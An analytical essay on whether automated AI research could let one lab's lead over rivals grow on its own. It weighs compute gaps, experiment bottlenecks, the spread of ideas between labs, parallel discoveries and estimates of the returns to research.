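The lag depends on how fast compute grows. If both labs' compute only doubled each year, a twofold gap would put the follower 12 months behind instead of seven. The lag would also lengthen if the leader's compute grew faster than the follower's. If the leader's compute grew 3.3-fold a year and the follower's grew threefold, the follower's lag in compute would increase by about a month a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry as a whole. That suggests a widening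 gap between these two labs and the average user of AI chips, but it is little evidence about the gap between the two of them.

### A model of leader and follower

The derivation leaves out both the spread of ideas and the loop through revenue. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, includes both. His model describes two countries or groups of countries, so its numbers don't transfer to labs, but labs could face the same feedbacks. It follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in their hardware. All are in logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality. In simplified notation, the model is

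change in quality gap = head start + k · (quality gap) + b · (deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = head start + c · (quality gap) − d · (deployment gap) − hardware brake

change in hardware gap = head start + m · (income gap) − e · (hardware gap)

The head starts are temporary advantages that fade after 3 to 24 months. The term with b represents learning from use, and c represents the extra deployment that better AI makes possible. The brake applies when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, so that the leader learns only from the AI its hardware can run. The term with m represents income that pays for more hardware, and d and e measure how quickly the follower catches up in deployment and hardware, respectively.

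The most important number is k, the effect of the quality gap on its own growth. If k is negative, imitation and the spread of ideas shrink the gap faster than any feedback from better AI to faster research widens it. At k = −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. If k is positive, the feedback is stronger and the gap grows by itself. In the derivation above, which has no spillover, the corresponding change of sign happens at rs = 1. Spillover would raise that threshold, because the leader's gains from feedback would also have to exceed what the follower learns from the leader.

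A gap can still grow when k is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when b · c, the strength of the loop between quality and deployment, exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates, −k and d. When hardware is scarce, income can widen the gap instead, because the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns more from it. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which such feedbacks make a lead grow.

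Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In 2,024 of them, about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share ranged from 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. About a fifth of the runs converged. A longer head start made the gap more extreme but hardly changed whether it would eventually close.

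The value of k was positive in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme cases (96 per cent). In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years in these cases and about 14.5 years in the rest.

The headline share reflects the chosen range of k more than the likely future. Sytsma drew k evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs should have had a positive k from the start. That implies nearly four in five runs with a positive k reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

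The upper end of the range is also partly an assumption about spillover. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposes that automation makes the leader's software progress four times as fast. The extra growth is three times 1.4. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after ideas have spread:

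0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up remained, the result would be 0.21, and positive values would make up about two fifths of the range. Another problem is that the calculation measures how much the quality gap grows each year because only the leader has automated, whereas k is growth per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, which is a gap of 1 in logarithms. A leader could therefore gain 0.5 a year from automating first even if its lead were not self-reinforcing.

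The simulations are more informative about what a follower could do. Sytsma introduced countermeasures once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest package, which slowed the leader's AI progress and restricted its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases where k was negative, but in only 12 per cent of those where k was positive. With a positive k, the lead comes mainly from AI improving AI, and the package left that feedback largely intact. If introduced while the gap was still small, the same package prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the positive-k cases.

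## Two cases that leads will not reinforce themselves

In the equations of the previous section, a lead grows by itself only if better algorithms give the leader much more research and rivals learn little from it. Critics dispute both conditions. Some accept that a lab's progress depends on its own compute, but think the need for experiments will stop the gains from compounding. Others think every serious lab will keep getting good ideas, either by copying them or because its own AI researchers find them separately.

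### Experiments that thinking can't replace

*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay by Jack Wiseman and Duncan McClements in Inference Magazine, argues that labs run short of compute for experiments before they run short of ideas. A researcher costs at most a few million dollars a year, while the chips for experiments cost billions. A lab with idle chips would therefore hire more people to use them, so a well-run lab should always have more ideas than it can test. The essay quotes Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, who guessed that its Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute.

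AI researchers could make this shortage worse. Wiseman and McClements guess that a lab spends about 60 per cent of its compute on customers and only about 10 per cent on experiments, and they expect AI researchers to compete with the experiments for chips. They conclude that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human's, the lab should run no copies of it and use the chips to test the human's ideas.

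Labs haven't behaved that way. OpenAI and Anthropic run agents at a very large scale, mostly to write code and to run and monitor experiments. An agent can justify the compute it uses on that work even if its ideas are no better than anyone else's.

Experiments also take time. Suppose a researcher spends two days designing and coding an experiment, the experiment runs on the chips for four days, and the researcher spends another day interpreting the result. If AI cut the three days of human work to nothing, each round would take four days instead of seven, and research would go 1.75 times as fast. To go any faster, the lab would have to shorten the experiments or run more of them side by side, which takes more chips. A rival that automated the same work would get the same speedup.

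The largest improvements may need the most compute to find. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only in large models. Josephson's team tested several on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three advances that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Advances that depend on scale, above all the Transformer, can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more in large models. Josephson suggests that they account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, looked unimpressive when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models that weren't short of memory.

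*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study of Transformers and LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Most of the innovations they tested gave a similar, small compute saving at every scale. Together, these reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten, which is under 10 per cent of the total improvement extrapolated to the largest training runs they considered. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore be the effect of more compute, and a lab couldn't get that part just by thinking harder.

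Tom Davidson answers that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, more than most outsiders can get. Josephson's own evidence has an important gap, because it covers only pre-training and the later phases of training often involve many experiments on smaller models.

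Even a lab with plenty of chips might run out of easy improvements. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball starts with a figure for progress under human researchers from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ball treats it as a fourfold gain in efficiency a year. If people already find most of the worthwhile improvements, Ball suggests, automation might raise this to eightfold, or only to 4.8-fold. A lab that automated a year before its rival would gain a factor of two at eightfold, but only 1.2 at 4.8-fold, much less than it would get from having twice as many chips. Ball offers these figures as possibilities, not forecasts. He thinks it unlikely that efficiency gains would grow in proportion to the number of automated researchers, but he expects automation and new data centres together to bring at least a step change in the pace of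 AI progress.

### A shortage of a lab's own compute

If experiments are the bottleneck, algorithmic progress won't necessarily stay common to the whole field, because the scarce experiment compute belongs to particular labs. Suppose one lab has chips for 100 experiments a month and another has chips for 50, and each has AI researchers that could propose thousands. Better AI researchers wouldn't let either lab run more experiments. The larger lab would still run twice as many as the smaller one, and it could keep the results to itself.

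Progress in this example is entirely endogenous, but the lead doesn't compound because better algorithms don't produce more research (the pass-through s from the previous section is zero). The leader's advantage in algorithmic efficiency settles at q^r, where q is its advantage in compute and r is the return to research. If Douglas's guess holds for algorithms, ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, so λ is about 0.7. With β = 1, r is also about 0.7. A lab with twice the compute would then end up with algorithms about 1.6 (2^0.7) times as good and about 3.2 times the effective compute. Its lead would stay at that size for as long as it had twice the compute.

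People who doubt that progress will run away can still expect compute to decide who leads. Wiseman and McClements say having the most compute might even determine which lab builds an AI researcher first. Josephson expects labs with more compute to keep an advantage because they can run experiments large enough to reveal the advances that depend on scale.

The advantage stays fixed only if the ratio of the labs' compute does, and a leader could increase that ratio by earning more and buying more chips. Wiseman and McClements thought this would be hard. When they wrote, rivals often released comparable models within months, and customers could switch suppliers by changing a line of code. A leader had to pay for its research from the income it earned in the short time before competition drove down its high prices. But these claims about the market for models could be wrong even if experiments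 remained the bottleneck.

### If AI chose better experiments

The usual reply is that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment. If five of a lab's 100 experiments lead to an improvement, an AI researcher that picked experiments well enough to raise that number to ten would help as much as doubling the lab's chips. The lab with the best model would benefit first, and the improvements would help it build a model with even better judgement. So s can rise above zero even though thinking never replaces an experiment. Wiseman and McClements accept this point. They expect AI systems eventually to be better than the best human researchers at predicting which experiments will work, with only a limited effect on research before then.

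*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in October 2026. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language models, along with their code. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five cheap experiments per paper, forecast whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 proposals, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

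Based on the auditors' judgments and a search for earlier work, 194 of the experiments were rated sound, valuable and new. The models were less good at choosing among them. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. The forecasts were better than a guess from the base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the list of proposals.

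This is limited evidence that current models choose experiments well, and it comes from tests that ran for at most 45 minutes on a single chip. A lab choosing among large training runs has more to gain from good judgement, and has private records of earlier failures to learn from. In Anthropic's test of next steps, a newer Claude model beat the researchers' own choices more often than an older one had, which suggests that models' judgement is improving. But the labs don't yet seem to rely on it for their largest decisions. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier labs was using agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

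### How much of the field works elsewhere

The other objection is that a lab may get many of its ideas from outside. In online discussion of *AI 2027*, one critic guessed that a leading lab might employ 500 researchers, while 10,000 or even 100,000 people outside it did work that might advance AI. AI systems that replaced the 500 would leave the outsiders' contribution unchanged. Replacing the outsiders too could be much harder, because some progress may come from people who pursue an unusual idea for poor reasons and turn out to be right. A lab can't reproduce that kind of search by automating its own researchers. The critic did not fully endorse this possibility, but added that a lab might be no more self-sufficient in algorithms than it is in hardware.

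If that is right, speeding up a lab's own research does little for its total progress. In the previous section's example, the lab produced 30 per cent of its progress itself, so doubling that part raised the total by 30 per cent. If the lab produced only 10 per cent, the total would rise by 10 per cent.

Another participant replied that most people who contribute to AI research work at about ten organisations, all of which have powerful models and a good share of the world's compute. Research outside any one lab would then speed up too. This supports the idea that overall progress could accelerate, but it weakens the case for a self-reinforcing lead, because every lab would benefit as long as the organisations kept learning from one another.

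They have often done so without much help from the inventor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several labs also built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Some used several times less training compute than OpenAI did. Automated researchers could shorten such work further, since much of it is reading, guessing at missing details and testing the guesses.

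But the testing takes compute. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can draw on other labs' discoveries, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A follower that knows what to build may still need its own compute to work out how to build it.

### The same discovery twice

Labs could also reach the same idea independently. They seldom reveal how they improve their algorithms, so the clearest examples come from mathematics and computer science, where they publish proofs.

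In July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof in quantum cryptography, and Seyoon Ragavan posted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. The problem was whether an efficient scheme could, without unproven assumptions, stop an eavesdropper from turning one encrypted message into two readable copies. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, neither team knew about the other, and both credited the same AI model with the central idea. Scientific American identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ananth and Sahai ran it through a system that proposes and criticises solutions, while Ragavan directed it in two-hour stretches. Both teams had heard the problem at the same institute earlier that month, which partly explains the coincidence.

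Different models can also reach the same result. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Самойлова (2026) reported the refutations in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, an article for the Russian science magazine N + 1.

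Elsewhere, news of one lab's success helped direct another's effort. After an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, Anthropic employees tried Claude Mythos on it. Mythos solved it too, often by a different route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on the rest. A week later, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had used roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

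A lab with little compute could have heard the same rumours but been unable to act on them. Parallel discovery therefore mainly helps rivals that are already close to the leader. It also differs from spillover because each lab uses its own compute to make the whole discovery. Two labs' algorithms could improve at the same rate, as if following a common trend, even though each lab's progress depended entirely on its own compute.

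Such coincidences are probably more likely in mathematics than in AI research. Anyone can read the same precisely stated problem and check a proof without a training run. An AI lab chooses from a vast number of possible changes to its training methods, and a rival may not know that the lab has found anything.

### How alike are different models' ideas?

Parallel discovery is more likely if different labs' models tend to propose the same research, and in Kanke's experiment they often did. About 44 per cent of the proposals matched an experiment on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written separately. For one paper, the four larger models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or as a team. The models differed on less obvious experiments. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, supplied two thirds of the proposals that went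 beyond the paper in ways reviewers thought few researchers would list.

Models from different developers also tend to propose the same kinds of project. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models from five developers the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas involved connecting separate lines of research, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. All nine models had this bias. But two projects can both connect existing work and have nothing else in common.

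Other researchers measure how similar the ideas themselves are by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A score of 1 means the closest possible match. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses based on papers in materials science and biology. In materials science, hypotheses from different providers scored 0.64 on average, and repeated hypotheses from one model scored 0.72. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. These figures suggest that a lab would gain only a little variety by using a rival's model alongside its own.

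That doesn't show that the models' ideas are more alike than people's. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), a study of 219,655 AI-generated ideas across 12 fields, does include a human comparison. Ideas from different models in the same research area were closer together than human papers were, but only by about 5 per cent on the paper's measure of distance. Four of the five models were also small ones that a leading lab wouldn't use for research.

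*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to the same open-ended request, such as one for a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier work used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and almost any two answers to the same request would look alike by that standard. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. The original answers still passed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as these pairs, so some of the effect remains.

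Labs working on the same problem won't necessarily find the same solution either. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents took up the same research directions as people but almost never proposed the same approach. Two AI systems might agree more often than an AI and a person do. Together with Kanke's results, the *IdeaTaste* finding suggests that rival labs will often find the obvious next step at about the same time. A leader is more likely to keep an unusual idea to itself, at least until someone else learns that it works.

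### What a leader could still borrow

A lab that is far ahead may already know most of what others could teach it. Nearly all its progress would then come from its own work, so automation would speed up nearly all of it. Automation would also make the loss of outside ideas matter less. In the earlier example of a 15-fold speed-up, losing all outside ideas would slow the lab from 5.2 to 4.5 times its original pace, a fall of 13 per cent. Before automation, the same loss would have slowed it by 70 per cent.

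This reply works better for a lab that is ahead in everything than for one that is ahead overall, because an overall leader can still lack a useful method that a smaller rival has. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek, with far less compute than the leading American labs, developed new methods for saving memory and for training models by trial and error.

A large lead doesn't stop rivals from catching up either. In Gan's model, knowledge flows from the leader to the follower, and the follower gains more each month the further behind it is. When the leader has nothing left to borrow, its lead is safe only if it can keep its discoveries secret or its own research outpaces what rivals learn from it.

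### Where the three views part

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in a November 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, warned that the debate about runaway software progress rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. The disagreement between those who expect self-reinforcing leads, those who expect a fixed advantage from compute and those who expect ideas to keep spreading comes down to four questions:

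1. Can AI labour replace experiments, and does better research pay back enough to keep progress accelerating? If experiments remain the bottleneck and ideas get harder to find, more compute buys a lasting advantage but not a growing one.
2. How much of a lab's knowledge travels with people? If rivals learn mainly by hiring one another's researchers, replacing those researchers with AI could make leads last longer.
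3. What leaks by other routes? Released models, publications and theft could keep rivals close even if nobody changed jobs.
4. What does the record show? Self-reinforcing leads should widen as labs automate, even between labs whose compute grows at the same rate. If ideas keep spreading, the gaps should stay small even where one lab has much more compute than another.

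## Whether AI labour can replace experiments and keep research accelerating

Better models and algorithms let a lab get more AI labour out of the chips it already has. For research to keep accelerating, that labour has to make up for experiments the lab lacks the compute to run. The faster research must also improve the AI systems doing it enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The evidence on both points is thin, and much of it comes from years when people did the research.

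### What extra thinking is worth

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If researchers become 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute and σ is 2, a lab that minimises its costs will use about 20 per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 5 per cent more, because extra experiments are of little use without people to plan and interpret them. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

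The same number determines what a lab gains when AI labour becomes abundant. If thinking (L) and experiments (E) have equal weight, the usual formula for research effort is

R = (½ · E^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0 this becomes the smaller of E and L, and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of their product. If both start at 1 and only thinking grows, research effort rises to:

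| σ | With 100 times the thinking | With 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 35 | about 3,200 |

At σ = 0.5, adding AI labour can at most double research effort. As AI labour grows, better algorithms add less and less to research, so a lead in compute brings a fixed advantage in algorithms. If σ is 1 or more, extra AI labour keeps adding to research, and gains can compound.

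### Opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity σ from labs' spending on staff and compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that AI did no research in those years and that each lab chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted. Under those assumptions, it should be possible to estimate σ from how the mix shifted as prices changed.

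Their first version uses compute itself as the input. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, labs bought so much more of it per employee that its share of research spending rose. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. In this version, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

The second version counts only near-frontier experiments, those large enough to be informative about the lab's biggest models. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that run's size then costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, but labs spent a growing share of their budgets on them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the guesswork included. The model doesn't allow negative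 values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which staff and experiments are perfect complements.

Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage in the second version. They reduce the compute needed for a trial run and for a full-sized run by the same proportion, and Whitfill and Wu assume that the number of useful experiments depends on the ratio between the two.

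Whether software alone could produce runaway progress depends largely on the version used. In the Jones equation, the first version requires the return to research, λ/β, to be above 1, which is possible. The second requires β to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the same runaway growth.

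Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, with a third as much on research compute as on training, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. In the second version, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so one of the two inputs never varies. In the first version, σ fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they changed how they calculated compute prices, although they describe all their checks as qualitatively similar. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

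### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments would grow as before.

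The summary gives a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, but the lowest estimate from a researcher was only 1.5 times, with three years of progress taking two. The highest was 20 times, or 60 years of progress in three. If 900 times the labour doubles the pace of progress, and each doubling of labour raises the pace by the same percentage, that percentage is about 7 per cent. For a 20-fold speed-up, it is about 36 per cent.

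Most of the five respondents named the time and compute that experiments take as the main constraint, but they disagreed about how much it could be eased by better thinking. One thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would make them ten times as fast, while another put the gain at 15 to 20 per cent. Forethought found the five through its authors' professional networks, and they answered before AI agents did much research. The scenario is also generous because it gives the copies free compute.

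*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question by taking labour away. It compares three imaginary companies that each use 10 million chip-years of compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

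SlowCorp employs only median researchers, while AutomatedCorp employs only the world's best. AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one year. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. The essay argues that if losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up at least tenfold. Its best guess for the speed-up is about 20-fold.

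This symmetry fails if thinking and experiments are complements. With σ = 0.5 in the formula above, cutting thinking to a hundredth reduces research effort to a fiftieth, but multiplying thinking by a hundred only doubles research effort. The essay treats this as possible but unlikely to matter much, because the compute behind machine-learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and both inputs are still useful. One commenter objects that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown like that. This distinction between compute and the number of near-frontier experiments also separates Whitfill and Wu's two versions. A reply suggests that a lab could stop enlarging its training runs. If it designed its algorithms for runs a thousandth of the size, it could run many more tests near that scale, but it would give up roughly four years' worth of algorithmic progress.

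Another commenter points out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and not enough time to finish a normal training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed other methods, and nobody knows how fast it would be.

A small test by METR, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. METR measured how much agents sped up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spent more on the task. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, but they suggest that a lab can't yet count on continued progress just by buying more agent-hours.

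### When gains compound

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The last two numbers together make up the pass-through s from the two-lab model, so this is the same threshold, rs = 1, at which a lead becomes self-reinforcing if nothing spreads. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

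They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the gain in capability. Across models, tripling training compute goes with a score about 7 points higher, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency would do the same. The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive than the older one did.

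For comparison, they look at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released by Anthropic in February 2025) to Opus 4.8. At the start, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have compounded to about ninefold.

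The model of two labs uses a pass-through of 0.585, which is 9 per cent per point multiplied by 6.5. At that value each round of gains is smaller than the last, whereas at 15 per cent per point the rounds would stay about the same size.

### How firm the threshold is

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates range widely. If research effort triples every year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list imply these thresholds:

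| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier-sized models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
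| Ho, best guess for the whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The observed 9 per cent would already be enough under the last estimate. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI's use of inference for internal coding has risen steeply. For a given rate of algorithmic progress, faster growth in effort would imply a lower return and a higher threshold.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. It relies on the Anthropic staff survey, whose fourfold estimate is doubtful. It also pairs that estimate, which was for Claude Mythos Preview, with the ECI score of another model, Opus 4.8. Labour is also only part of research effort. If labour accounts for 30 per cent of the effort and experiments for the rest, making labour four times as productive raises total effort only 1.5-fold, or 2.6 per cent per ECI point.

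An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the latest models would have added about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

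They also suggest another way to estimate the figure, based on how a lab spends its money. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running them. For a 15 per cent gain, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on inference compute for research if the upper value is right, and slightly more than all of it if the lower value is right. The 15-to-30 range is uncertain because it combines two studies of different tasks and generations of models.

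Even if the condition holds for a while, the acceleration may be brief. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process almost free would nearly halve the total cost, but the cost would then barely fall until someone improved the other process. The first lab to do this would have an almost twofold cost advantage, but its lead would stop growing.

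Revenue could make up for a weak algorithmic feedback loop. In an April 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues analysed networks of feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration but might do so together. Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI by combining the algorithmic loop with slower loops through revenue. With the numbers above, the algorithmic loop supplies about 0.6 of the 1 needed to sustain an acceleration. Training compute could supply the rest if each extra ECI point raised the money available for that compute by about 6 per cent. Revenue may also favour a leading lab more than the calculation implies, because a lab's revenue depends on how its models compare with its rivals'.

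### Algorithms that need large training runs

The value of 6.5 assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency is as good as doubling training compute, whatever the size of the model. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on Transformers and LSTMs contradict this, because most of the gain they measured came from methods that help more in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas for capability, C, in terms of algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

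usual assumption: C = A · T

extreme dependence on scale: C = min(A, T) · T

If A and T are both 100, both formulas give 10,000. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 but the lab gets no more chips, the first formula gives 100,000, while the second still gives 10,000 because the lab's training runs are too small to use the better algorithms. Under the second formula, automated research produces methods that will help only when the lab gets more chips.

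Such methods can also enlarge a lead in compute even when every lab knows them. A rival with the same algorithms and three times the training compute would reach 90,000 on the second formula, which is nine times the smaller lab's result, compared with only three times on the first formula. Sharing ideas freely would therefore not be enough to keep the smaller lab close.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their growing compute made those methods worth finding. A lab with a fixed supply of chips might direct its AI researchers towards methods that work in small runs, which academic groups already look for to some extent.

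DeepSeek's experience supports both explanations. Josephson notes that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. Export controls had limited DeepSeek's chip supply, and the company found ways to manage with less. But Josephson observes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, so a developer with far fewer chips would have gained less from them.

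### If AI did all the research

Most of the calculation so far concerns labs that still employ many human researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider a lab that has automated everything. They assume that research effort then grows in proportion to software quality, which makes s equal to 1. In that case, progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1.

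They take the return from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's November 2025 essay, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages across the areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

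This calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for the return extends well below 1, where progress would slow. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to accept, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of discovery. If λ were 1 and the return stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

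Chan, Winter and colleagues say that estimates of the return to research could be too high or too low. The data come from years of rapid growth in compute, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make them too low. The researchers also note that training runs can take three months or more, which could limit how quickly one model helps to produce the next, although labs can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

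Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of software quality fails to distinguish two requirements. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research each unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks with very little compute, the lab still has to wait for people to do the rest. If AI becomes able to do nearly all the tasks while its efficiency stays the same, the lab has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Research keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

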